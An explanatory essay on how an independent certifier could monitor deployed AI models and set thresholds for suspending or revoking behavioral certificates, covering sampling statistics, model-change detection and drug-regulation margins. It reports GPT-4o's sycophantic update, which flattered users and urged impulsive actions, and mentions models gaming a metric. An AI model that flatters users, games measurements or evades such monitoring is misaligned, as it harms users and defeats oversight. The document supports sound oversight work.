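# Revocation thresholds for the continuous behavioral certification of deployed AI models

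## What a behavioral certificate promises and what it means to revoke one

A behavioral certificate is a statement by an independent body, the certifier, that a deployed AI model stays within stated limits, such as a limit on how often it complies with harmful requests. The certifier can later suspend or revoke the certificate. The provider is the company that serves the model to users and can change it.

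Behavioral certification borrows from the certification of ordinary products and services. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for such work, defines certification as third-party attestation, in which someone independent of the supplier, and with no interest as a user, states that an object meets specified requirements. A note to the definition adds that this statement does not by itself carry a contractual or legal guarantee. A certificate therefore has force only to the extent that others rely on it, as when a hospital buys only certified systems or a law requires a certificate for deployment.

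Certifying behavior also differs from certifying good management. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) contrasts ISO 42001, a standard for how a whole organization governs its AI, with AIUC-1, under which assessors test a particular AI agent in the setting where it runs. The setting matters because users never interact with the model alone. The provider adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words) and filters that block some requests and answers, chooses defaults such as how long the model reasons, and runs everything on serving software. Any of these can change the output, so a meaningful certificate has to name the model version, the safeguards around it and the use it covers.

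For general-purpose models, continuous behavioral certification with numerical revocation thresholds is mostly a proposal. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe continuous monitoring as part of a long-term vision. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) sketches certificates that lapse after incidents or unapproved changes. AIUC-1 is already in operation, but it relies on quarterly red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures), according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

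### Why a test made at release goes out of date

Providers update their models often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year of its launch. One update, fully rolled out on April 25, 2025, made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's evaluations before launch had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy. It began a full rollback three days later. A certificate issued that March would no longer have described the deployed model after the update. If it had covered only compliance with harmful requests, weekly tests of that property might have shown nothing wrong.

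A product's behavior can change even when the model does not. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had sat idle for an hour, and added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers. These changes reduced quality, not safety, but a certifier who tested the model through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call it, would have missed them because the API was unaffected.

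*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined over 13 months how long an audit result stays true. Models from five providers acted as a venture investor and decided whether to fund startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini ran the audit three times, with a total of 248,400 calls. A year after the September 2025 audit, providers had retired two of the four models it covered and withdrawn a third from the access route that the audit used. The fourth was still available under the same name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias, with its preference for founders from elite universities reduced to about four fifths of its original size. Facchini separates two causes. In "version drift", the provider changes how it delivers a model whose name still refers to the same thing, and in "product drift", it replaces or removes what the name refers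 to. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice, in documentation that they can edit themselves, and in both cases that Facchini could check, the provider had missed its own notice period.

Even a provider that announces an update may not know everything the update does. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) describes giving two open models four ordinary updates in a row, on medicine, law, policy and factual corrections, and measuring how far their behavior moved outside the areas the updates had declared. This drift reached 19.0% in a Qwen model and 41.1% in a Llama model. A training method that anchored the rest of the model's behavior reduced it to 4.3% and 5.8%. Because some drift remained even with this method, a certifier cannot take a provider's description of an update as a full account of its effects.

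A model's environment can also change while the model stays the same. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 2022 interviews with AI engineers, auditors and researchers, cites the grocery service Instacart. Its system for predicting which products were in stock or replaceable fell from 93% to 61% accuracy in March 2020, when the pandemic changed how people shopped. The interviewees doubted that any fixed period of validity, such as three years, could suit AI systems, even those that had not been retrained.

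Brundage and colleagues estimate that some audit conclusions stay useful for days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions fail. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* reports that audits are usually six to twelve months apart. It proposes instead an automated flow of evidence to an outside auditor, whose reports go to an authority that decides whether to issue or revoke the certificate. More frequent testing keeps findings current, but it also produces scores that fluctuate, and somebody has to decide which changes matter.

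### What the certifier measures and what it can take away

Suppose a certifier approves a chat model after finding that it complies with 1% of harmful requests. The certificate holds only while the true rate stays below 2%. Each week the certifier sends the model 1,000 harmful requests from a hidden test pool and counts each one the model complies with as a failure. The provider has not seen the prompts in this pool and cannot tell them from ordinary use.

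The *certified property* is a measurable behavior and its limit, here compliance with harmful requests below 2%. The *reference* is the measured behavior with which the certifier compares all later measurements, here the 1% compliance found at certification. The *tolerance* is how much change from the reference the certificate allows, here any rise of less than one percentage point.

The limit applies to the true rate, which is the share of failures the certifier would find if it could keep drawing prompts from the pool forever. The certifier can't observe this rate and sees only weekly scores, which move for two sorts of reasons. *Fluctuation* is movement in the scores while the underlying behavior stays within tolerance. *Drift* is a real change in the underlying behavior, sudden or gradual, whatever its cause. Drift alone does not breach the certificate, so if the true rate rises slowly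 from 1% to 1.4%, the model has drifted but the certificate still stands. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a statistical test with the same allowance, in which the user sets a tolerance and smaller changes should not raise an alarm. One of the test's two intended uses is for a regulator who has certified a model and can afterwards reach it only through an API.

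The certifier has two sanctions. *Suspension* is a temporary loss of the certificate that ends when the provider meets set conditions. *Revocation* ends the certificate outright, and the provider must apply again. ISO/IEC's vocabulary has the same two sanctions, but it calls revocation "withdrawal" and allows partial suspension, so a certifier could suspend a model's approval for medical advice and leave the rest in place. Its leading example of a reason is worded identically for both sanctions: the object no longer fulfills the requirements. The vocabulary doesn't specify how sure the certifier must be of that, or when a lapse calls for revocation rather than suspension, so a revocation threshold has to specify both.

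### The two errors and who pays for them

A certifier can revoke a sound model's certificate or leave one in force on a model that has drifted past its limit. Reducing one error usually makes the other more common, and the two errors hurt different people.

Wrongful revocation first harms the provider, who has to go through certification again, which may be expensive. Brecker and colleagues' interviewees reported that after a change assessors very often have to re-examine the entire system, because they cannot tell in advance which parts the change has affected. Wrongful revocation also harms the provider's customers, since a company that has built a product on the certified model must either switch to another or explain why it is running an uncertified one. The harm grows as more depends on the certificate. *AI Deployment Authorisation* makes a system's right to operate depend on it, so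 a mistaken revocation would take a working service away from its users.

The interviewees said that organizations often avoid retraining their systems for fear of undesirable changes. Over time, a certifier with a reputation for revoking on thin evidence would give providers another reason not to update a model, even when the update would make it safer.

Missed drift mostly harms people who have no part in the decision. When GPT-4o turned sycophantic, it affected ChatGPT's users, some of whom relied on it for deeply personal advice. Facchini points out that businesses deploying someone else's model are also exposed, because they answer for its decisions although the provider controls its behavior. Sometimes the company running the system bears the loss, as in Brecker and colleagues' example of Zillow, a property company whose algorithm kept overestimating the value of the houses it bought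 as the market changed. Zillow noticed late, lost $304 million and closed its house-buying business. A certificate can make missed drift more harmful than it would be with no certificate, because customers who trust it may stop checking for themselves.

A certifier will hear more about certificates it wrongly revokes than about drifted models it misses. A provider learns of a revocation the same day and has lawyers to contest it, while a person who got a harmful answer from a drifted model cannot know that the model had drifted or that a certifier had missed it. This pushes the certifier toward leniency, and the pressure is stronger if the provider also pays its fees, which is partly why Brundage and colleagues call for other ways of paying auditors. These pressures are a reason to fix the threshold before any alarm arrives, when nobody yet knows whose certificate is at stake.

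### Seventeen failures in week 9

For eight weeks the scores give no cause for concern. In week 9 the certifier counts 17 failures in 1,000 prompts, or 1.7%, which is well above the 1% reference but still below the 2% limit. The certifier must then decide how to respond.

The trouble is sampling error, the gap between the rate in one batch of prompts and the true rate, which arises because a batch is only a sample. If the true rate is still exactly 1%, the average week will bring 10 failures, but one week will bring 7 and another 13 through nothing but the luck of the draw. The standard error measures the typical size of this gap. For a true rate *p* and *n* independent prompts it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which for *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 1,000 comes to 0.0031, or 0.31 percentage points. In counts, that is about 3 failures either side of 10. The week 9 score lies 0.7 percentage points above the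 reference, or 2.2 standard errors. (The formula covers only the luck of the draw. Scores have other ordinary reasons to move, and these widen the spread.)

Say the certifier had decided to raise an alarm at 17 or more failures. That rule's false-alarm probability is the chance that a model within tolerance triggers an alarm. For a model whose failure rate is still 1%, this chance is about 2.6% in any given week.

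The 2.6% figure is the chance that a sound model produces such a count, not the chance that this model is sound, which also depends on how common drift was to begin with. A count of exactly 17 is about six times as likely at a true rate of 2% as at 1%. If those were the only two possibilities, and the certifier had previously put the chance that the model had reached 2% at one in twenty, the week 9 result should raise that chance to about one in four. That is reason to worry, although the odds would still be three to one that the model had not changed.

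A rule's power is the probability that it raises an alarm when the behavior has drifted by a stated amount. If the true failure rate has risen to 2%, a rule that raises an alarm at 17 failures in 1,000 prompts does so in about 78% of weeks. Raising the threshold to 20 failures, which is the limit itself, would cut false alarms at a true rate of 1% to about 0.3% of weeks. But it would also cut power to about 53%, so the certifier would miss a model at the limit nearly every other week. With a fixed number of prompts, the certifier can reduce one error only by increasing the other. More prompts reduce both, but slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many.

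The 2.6% false-alarm probability applies to each weekly batch. If the batches are independent, a model whose failure rate stays at 1% has a 21% chance of reaching 17 failures at least once in nine weeks, and a 75% chance of doing so within a year. A certifier that revoked at the first count of 17 would therefore, within a year, revoke the certificates of most models whose failure rate had not changed. Richter and colleagues reject naive repeated testing for continuous monitoring because each additional test is another opportunity for a false alarm.

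Yet 17 failures do not show that the model still meets the certificate's terms either. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 2%, which the certificate forbids, would produce 17 or fewer in about three weeks out of ten. The certifier could wait for week 10, send another few thousand prompts tomorrow, ask the provider what it has changed, or suspend the certificate in the meantime. Waiting leaves users at risk if the model has drifted, while suspending the certificate penalizes the provider for an unlucky batch if it has not.

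## How much scores move when nothing is wrong, and how to tell that the model was changed

Besides random sampling, a weekly score depends on which servers answered the prompts, at what hour, and how the grader judged the answers. If these other factors add much to the spread in weekly scores, the 17 failures in week 9 are less unusual than they look.

### Where ordinary variation comes from

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally picks each token by chance. It computes a number *zⱼ*, called a logit, for every token *j* in its vocabulary, and picks token *i* with probability exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*). When the temperature *T*, an adjustable setting, is close to 0, the model picks the token with the highest logit nearly every time, while at 1 it picks less likely tokens fairly often. So a model that has refused a harmful request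 nineteen times may comply the twentieth time, even though nobody has changed it.

Scores also depend on which prompts the certifier draws. Most harmful requests may never succeed while a few succeed half the time, so the model will look worse in a week when the certifier happens to draw more of those few.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness but not all of it. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated identical prompts 20 or 30 times at temperature 0. GPT-4o-mini produced on average five to seven different texts per prompt, and a small Llama model on a local machine produced two or three. A refusal worded in five ways counts as five texts here, so behavior varied less than the wording did. Much of this variation comes from the way providers serve their models. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log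 Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that a server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the other requests slightly alter the logits for each one. The next request may also go to a different processor. These tiny differences matter only where two tokens are nearly tied, but one different token early on can change the rest of the answer.

Scores may differ more during busy hours, when a provider short of capacity can trim prompts or send some requests to a quantized copy of the model, which stores its numbers less precisely and costs less to run. Routing faults have a similar effect. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at the worst point, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

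Somebody then has to decide which answers count as failures, and with 1,000 answers a week the certifier will probably use another language model. Suppose this grader misses 10% of real failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of refusals. If the certified model's true failure rate is 1%, the reported rate will be about 1.4%. If an update to the grader raises its wrong flags to 1%, the reported rate rises to 1.9%, almost at the limit, with no change in the certified model. Wrong flags raise the rate this much because refusals outnumber failures a hundred to one. A person can remove the wrong flags by reading every flagged answer, perhaps 15 or 20 a week. The certifier can also regrade the same stored answers every week, which would reveal any shift in the grader.

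### Separating the sources with repeated runs

A certifier can measure each source of variation by holding the others fixed. To estimate the sampling variance, it sends one prompt several times within a few minutes and measures the spread of the scores, which also includes batch effects. The prompt variance is the variance between different prompts' average scores, minus the part that sampling alone would produce. The certifier also sends the same prompts at other hours and on other days to see whether the average moves more than sampling explains. It grades the same answers twice to measure the grader's inconsistency.

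With *m* prompts, *k* answers to each and *d* separate sessions, the variance of the average score is roughly

σ²(prompt)/*m* + σ²(sampling)/*mk* + σ²(time)/*d*.

If a model never complies with 98% of the prompts in a pool and complies with the other 2% half the time, its true compliance rate is 1%. The prompt variance is 0.0049 and the sampling variance is 0.0050, which add up to 0.0099, the *p*(1 − *p*) in the formula for the standard error. Asking a thousand prompts once gives a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. Asking a hundred prompts ten times uses the same number of queries but gives 0.73 points, because only about two of the hundred prompts ever get the model to comply. Repeats are useful for estimating the two variances separately, but additional prompts reduce the weekly test's standard error more.

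The certifier could also reuse the same 1,000 prompts every week. The prompt variance would then drop out of any comparison between weeks, and the standard error would fall to 0.22 points. But the certifier would never learn whether those 1,000 prompts are typical of the pool, and the provider would get more chances to recognize them.

Variation over time is more troublesome, because extra prompts in the same session don't reduce it. Suppose the true failure rate varies from week to week, typically by 0.2 percentage points either side of 1%, which is well within tolerance. The spread of the weekly score grows only from 0.31 to 0.37 points, but the chance of 17 or more failures roughly doubles, from 2.6% to about 5%. Testing ten thousand prompts a week would cut the sampling error to 0.1 points but would not reduce the 0.2-point variation in the true rate.

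### One GPT-4o snapshot over three months

*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) tested whether the scores of a fixed GPT-4o snapshot change over time. The snapshot answered the same German Physics Olympiad question ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025, through the API and at temperature 1. The question awards a quarter of a point for each of four statements about batteries and light bulbs that the model judges correctly. The 6,930 answers averaged 0.632 out of 1, with no overall trend.

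Tschisgale and Wulff did find cycles. Fourier analysis, which splits a series into regular waves of different lengths, showed six significant periods between 8.6 hours and 7.3 days. Together these accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and for a swing of 0.139 from peak to trough. None of the periods was 24 hours. They attribute this to a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends, which should produce peaks at 21 and 28 hours. They found peaks at 21.0 and 30.9 hours.

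The cycles may exist, but they probably account for far less than 20% of the variance. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so sampling alone should give averages of ten answers a standard deviation of 0.260/√10, or 0.082. The published power and variance figures imply an actual standard deviation of about 0.083. Sampling therefore explains nearly all of the variance, and the cycles can hardly explain more than a few percent. Tschisgale and Wulff also tested about 88 frequencies, each at the 5% level, and reported no correction for the number of tests. Noise alone would have produced about four significant peaks, and peaks selected for their height always account for some of the variance.

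Chauvin and colleagues tracked the same snapshot from June to December 2025 with a much more sensitive method and detected no change. But their method compares one 24-hour window with the next, so a daily rhythm would have averaged out.

Even if the result is solid, it covers only one question and one model. It could refute the assumption that a fixed snapshot always performs the same, but a certifier could not use it to estimate how much compliance with harmful requests varies when the normal rate is 1%. Tschisgale and Wulff also did not test whether server load was the cause, though they suggest doing so by comparing the results with those of models run on local machines. Their recommendation to spread measurements evenly over a full week is still easy to follow. A certifier with 1,000 prompts could send about six an hour, so that any daily or weekly rhythm averages out.

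### Daily scores and slow discoveries

Public monitoring is usually coarser than this. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested models from seven companies on about a hundred everyday tasks, such as naming birds from photographs and decoding ciphers, running each model at most once a day between August 17 and 31, 2026. Every model's score fluctuated and none showed a steady trend. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, which averaged 73% and 72%, swapped places from one day to another.

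Such swings may be sampling error, though Cummins-Mburu and colleagues take them as a sign that models may improve and degrade after release. With a hundred pass-or-fail tasks and a score near 70%, sampling alone can produce a standard error of up to 4.5 points, so two models one point apart should change places often. DeepSeek's two models fluctuated most, but they took only the text tasks, about a third of the total, and scores swing more on a shorter test.

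The same problem affects the July 2026 episode. During a trial run, GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score so far, almost 75%, on July 26 and did worse the next day. On July 29 OpenAI announced that it had altered the model after release, and Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the alteration may explain the fall. It may, but a score usually falls after a record high, because a record is partly luck. Five runs a day would have shown whether scores differed more between the two days than within each day. But repeated runs are expensive. A full GardenBench run costs just under $50, and Chauvin and colleagues mention an earlier project, DailyBench, that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

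A provider with full access to its own systems can also be slow to find what has gone wrong. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on March 4, 2026, and restored it on April 7, 34 days later. The bug that discarded earlier reasoning lasted 15 days, and the system-prompt line was in place for four. Anthropic began to look into complaints in early March, but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problems. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause. The prompt line had passed several weeks of internal testing. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, but only after the company ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time. Fortune (2026) reported that by the time Anthropic explained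 the problems, several users said they had canceled their subscriptions.

A certifier that saw a 3% drop on one evaluation would probably attribute the drop to chance, and without repeated runs it would have no grounds to conclude otherwise.

### The prime numbers of 2023

A model's score can fall sharply even if the model has not lost any ability. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and reported that its accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always answered that it was not, so accuracy fell because the model's default answer had changed.

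Chen and colleagues then added an equal number of composites. Accuracy on the mixed test fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, the figures that Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite as evidence that models degrade. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50% on this test, so the June result fits the idea of a habit. The March result is too high to fit it, which suggests that the critics were only partly right. Chen and colleagues traced some of the fall to the June version's weaker tendency to reason step by step when told to, which is again more a change in how the model responded to the prompt than in what it could do.

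A certifier who sends only harmful requests makes the same mistake as the all-prime test. A model that began to refuse everything would score a perfect 0%, and one that became more willing to help in general would look as if it had lost its judgment about harm. Adding harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones would let the certifier tell these cases apart.

GardenBench shows that a grading rule can have a similar effect. It accepts only exact matches, and Anthropic's models often added their reasoning even though the prompt forbade it, so correct answers were marked wrong. Claude Fable 5 scored 15% on the ciphers, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 scored 73%. Formatting may well explain why the larger model scored lower.

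### Testing whether the served model is still the same

A certifier can test directly for a change to the model instead of inferring one from scores. The cheapest method uses log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities), which some APIs return with the answer. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output and record the log-probabilities of the top candidates, usually 5 to 20. They repeat the request and average each token's log-probabilities to reduce the noise from serving. Later they do the same again and average the absolute differences between each token's old and new averages.

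A permutation test checks whether the difference between the old and new responses is larger than chance would produce. The test pools the responses, splits the pool at random into two groups many times, and counts how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as the real one. If that almost never happens, the model behind the API has probably changed.

One trial tested detection methods on five open models and 58 deliberately altered versions of each. Some versions had a little extra training, and others had added noise or deleted weights. Accuracy was the probability that a changed model gets a higher test value than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 and could detect a single step of extra training. Running it hourly for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices. A test built on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions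 scored 0.878 and would cost $332 on the same schedule.

They tracked 189 endpoints (a model as offered by one provider) on live services from ten providers, every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 probable changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody confirmed any of the 37. When they contacted providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply. The method also needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could contact through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned.

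Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues therefore designed a test, B3IT, that needs only the model's output. It uses prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely first token, because at low temperature a tie makes even a tiny change in the model obvious in its answers. With two candidates, A and B, whose logits are *z*ᴬ and *z*ᴮ, the model picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(*z*ᴬ − *z*ᴮ)/*T*)). If the logits are equal, this is one half at any temperature *T*. If an update then raises *z*ᴬ by only 0.01, the exponent at a temperature of 0.001 becomes −10, and the model picks A 99.995% of the time. If A had started well ahead of B, the same update would have no visible effect.

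Exact ties should almost never occur, but limited numerical precision and nondeterministic serving make them common enough to be useful. B3IT tries short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that give more than one first token. It samples five of these 50 times each as a baseline, then three times each at every later check. In trials on nine open models, it reached an accuracy of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. These trials used other models and alterations, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 0.915. The researchers found usable prompts on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. In a separate run, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model twice the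 size.

Older methods compare whole samples of text. In Model Equality Testing, by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, the tester collects 50-token replies to 25 prompts and checks whether old and new replies differ more than replies within each sample do. This scored 0.670 at $146 a year in the log-probability trial, and a version at temperature 0 scored 0.88 for $67 in the B3IT trial. *You've Changed*, by Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), compares features of the text, such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. It applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a feature's whole distribution and not just its average, to thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets generated by each model. The test could tell different models apart, which is easier than detecting a small update to one model.

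### What a detected change should trigger

None of these methods measures the certified property, though tests for changed behavior, like the one by Richter and colleagues, come closer. A test that detects one step of extra training will also detect a routine software update on the server, and neither change necessarily affects compliance with harmful requests. Some changes make a model safer. A certifier who relied on this evidence alone would suspend certificates over routine maintenance.

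A detected change justifies an immediate retest of the certified property. With 4,000 fresh prompts, the standard error at a true rate of 1% is about 0.16 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 1% from 2% clearly. The certifier would not have to retest often. Chauvin and colleagues flagged 37 changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found eight with B3IT, mostly on cheap endpoints over a short period, which is a rate of between two and three per endpoint per year.

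The identity test's result also affects how the certifier should read an ordinary score. In week 9, the certifier started from a one in twenty chance that the model had reached 2%, and the estimate rose to about one in four. If the identity test had shown a change that week, the certifier might reasonably have started from one in three, and the 17 failures would have raised this to three in four. If the test had shown no change, the certifier might have started from one in a hundred and ended at about 6%. The starting figures are guesses, but the certifier should treat the same 17 failures as urgent if the test showed a change and can be patient if it didn't.

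The certifier can be patient only up to a point, because an unchanged model can still fail. Suppose, as in Anthropic's 2025 fault, that 16% of requests reach badly configured servers, and that on those servers the model complies with 5% of harmful requests instead of 1%. The overall rate becomes 1.64%, or about 16 failures in a typical week. B3IT would probably miss this, since five requests in six would still get the usual answers. An identity test run through the API would also miss faults like those in Claude Code. The certifier therefore has to keep running weekly behavioral tests through the product that users see, even when the identity test finds no change.

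## Choosing the reference and the size of change to tolerate

A certifier who tests often enough will find that almost every model has changed a little. Running more prompts cannot determine whether a change is large enough to act on.

### Detectably different or too different

Suppose the certifier enlarges its weekly test from 1,000 prompts to 100,000 and finds a failure rate of 1.15%, against a reference of 1.00%. The standard error is about 0.03 percentage points, so the rise is nearly five standard errors, and chance alone would produce a rise that large in roughly one week in a million. The model has almost certainly changed. But it complies with only 15 more harmful requests in every 10,000 and remains far below the 2% limit, so the change may well be harmless.

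An ordinary significance test takes as its null hypothesis that nothing has changed, so with enough prompts it will raise an alarm over any change, however small. The certifier should instead test the hypothesis that the true rate is still below 2%, as Richter and colleagues do when they build a tolerance into their hypothesis. A score of 1.15% then gives no reason for an alarm, however many prompts it comes from.

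The certifier must also decide whether to act only after proving that the failure rate is above 2%, or to demand proof every week that it is below 2%. With 1,000 prompts and a 2.5% chance of error, proving that the rate is above the limit takes at least 30 failures, and proving that it is below takes at most 11. A count from 12 to 29, such as the 17 failures in week 9, proves neither. Demanding weekly proof would therefore be hard on providers, since a model still at 1% would fall short in about three weeks out of ten. With 4,000 prompts, the same model would nearly always pass.

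Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, warns that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. Two compressed versions of one model scored only 0.58 points apart on the same 1,000 math problems, but on 17.66% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong. Singh calculates that ruling out a two-point difference would have taken 2,730 problems. The number should be nearer 3,800 for the 80% chance of success Singh aims at, because Singh's formula covers ruling out a fall or a rise but not both at once.

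### How drug regulators set a margin

Drug regulators have long had to decide how much less effective a new drug may be than an existing one. When an effective treatment for a serious illness exists, giving trial patients a placebo is usually unethical, so a company compares its new drug with the existing treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the method in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). If *C* is the effect of the existing drug and *T* the effect of the new one, the null hypothesis is *C* − *T* ≥ *M*, where *M* is the non-inferiority margin. The trial shows non-inferiority if the whole 95% confidence interval for *C* − *T*, the range of differences that fit the data, lies below *M*.

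FDA distinguishes two margins. M1 is the existing drug's entire effect over a placebo, since a new drug that falls short by more than this may do nothing. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of that effect, and it cannot exceed M1. For example, a trial compared reteplase, a heart attack drug, with the existing drug, streptokinase. Earlier trials had found that streptokinase reduced mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with 2.1 points at the low end of the confidence interval. FDA took 2.1 points as M1 and decided that a new drug must not lose more than half of that, which made M2 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out a mortality increase of 1.05 points over streptokinase, and FDA approved the drug.

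Under this rule, a drug can be measurably worse and still pass if the whole confidence interval lies between zero and the margin. The model that scored 1.15% on 100,000 prompts is in the same position. Its failure rate has risen by between 0.08 and 0.22 percentage points, which is a measurable increase but less than one point.

FDA's guidance concerns how well drugs work, whereas a limit on harmful answers is closer to a safety margin. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), bases safety margins on an acceptable increase in risk. FDA's 2008 guidance on diabetes drugs set limits in two stages. Makers had to rule out an 80% increase in cardiovascular risk before approval and a 30% increase in the longer run. FDA (2020) later announced that it was withdrawing this guidance. A certifier could likewise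 issue a provisional certificate with a wide tolerance, then narrow the tolerance as test results accumulate.

Carelessly run trials make two drugs look more alike than they are, which FDA regards as a particular danger of this design. A certifier runs the same risk, because a pool of stale prompts that every model refuses would never reveal drift. The certifier can guard against this by running a deliberately weakened model through the same test. If that model also scores near 1%, the certified model's score is not evidence that it hasn't drifted.

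### An absolute limit, a relative margin or a distance

The 2% limit is absolute, so people can relate it directly to harm, and an error in measuring the reference does not affect it. But a model certified at 0.2% could become nine times worse without breaching the limit, even though something would plainly have gone wrong.

A margin relative to the certified version would catch this. If the certified rate is 0.2%, a certifier that allows it to double would accept up to 0.4%, while one that allows an extra percentage point would accept up to 1.2%. FDA notes that ratios tend to be steadier than differences when the underlying rate varies between groups of patients, and the same may hold when a certifier moves to harder prompts. But a relative margin rewards a provider whose model scores badly at certification, and it depends on a reference that is itself only an estimate.

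The certifier can avoid relying on an old estimate by sending each fresh prompt to both the certified version and the current one. If the versions give different results on a share *d* of the prompts, and the certifier wants to rule out a rise of *m*, the number of prompts needed is 6.2 × *d*/*m*², by Singh's formula. (The 6.2 assumes a 5% chance of error and an 80% chance of success when nothing has changed.) With *d* at 1% and *m* at one percentage point, that is about 620 prompts. Halving *m* quadruples the number. The method works only while the certified version is still running, and providers often retire a model within about a year.

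Both of these limits apply to a rate. When each answer instead gets a score, such as a toxicity score from 0 to 1, the average can hide a change. A model whose answers all score 0.1 has the same average as one that scores 0 nine times out of ten and 1 the tenth time, but only the latter produces severely toxic answers. Richter and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of scores. Their distance is

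*D* = max over φ of { average φ(certified score) − average φ(current score) },

where φ is any function from a permitted set and a small neural network searches for the one that separates the two versions most. The distance responds to a few extreme answers as well as to a shift in the average. Its weakness is that a value such as 0.0038 has no obvious meaning in terms of harm. For a pass-or-fail property it adds nothing, because it is then simply proportional to the difference between the two rates.

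### Improvements and trade-offs

An improvement does not breach an absolute ceiling or a margin that only limits how much worse a model may get, but it can breach a limit on the distance between distributions, which counts change in either direction. Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a model built for many languages, on translation. Aya's average score was 0.30 against Llama's 0.17, and their test detected a change in nearly every run after only 100 samples, as intended. A certifier who suspended certificates on this evidence would penalize a provider for improving its model.

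Still, a certifier should be cautious about better scores. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for the continuous certification of robots, points out that an improvement may come from gaming the metric, easier tasks or worse performance on something nobody measures. It would restrict a system's permissions automatically but extend them only after human review. A certifier of chat models could likewise investigate a sudden improvement without imposing a sanction.

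An update often improves one property and worsens another. Suppose an update halves compliance with harmful requests, from 1% to 0.5%, but doubles refusals of harmless ones, from 3% to 6%. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) accepts an update only if it is better on at least one measure and, on every other, not worse by more than the margin. If the margin for refusals of harmless requests is two percentage points, this update fails because they rose by three.

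Drug regulators are a little more flexible. The FDA says a wider clinical margin may be justified if the new drug has shown some other important advantage. The EMA does not let a company widen the margin in advance for advantages it only expects, but when making its final decision it can consider advantages the trial has demonstrated. The EMA's approach suits a certificate better. The certifier would set a margin for each property beforehand, and people would judge any trade-off between properties after seeing both results. If a gain on one property automatically excused a loss on another, the margins would no longer protect people from that loss.

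### Where the number can come from

The best basis for a tolerance is an estimate of harm. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests a day. Each one-point rise in the percentage it complies with then means 10 more harmful answers a day, or 3,650 a year. If one in a thousand of these leads to a serious injury, a one-point tolerance permits three or four extra injuries a year. Nobody has a good figure for how often a harmful answer leads to an injury, but the calculation still shows why one tolerance cannot cover every kind of request. A certifier might accept an extra point for insults but not for instructions on making weapons. Similarly, for automated decisions, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action costs much more than a human review.

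Setting the tolerated change as a fraction of the reference is not enough by itself. EMA points out that losing a large part of an existing drug's effect is not necessarily acceptable just because the drug is very effective. Likewise, anyone who sets a rule that compliance may double still has to consider what effect doubling would have.

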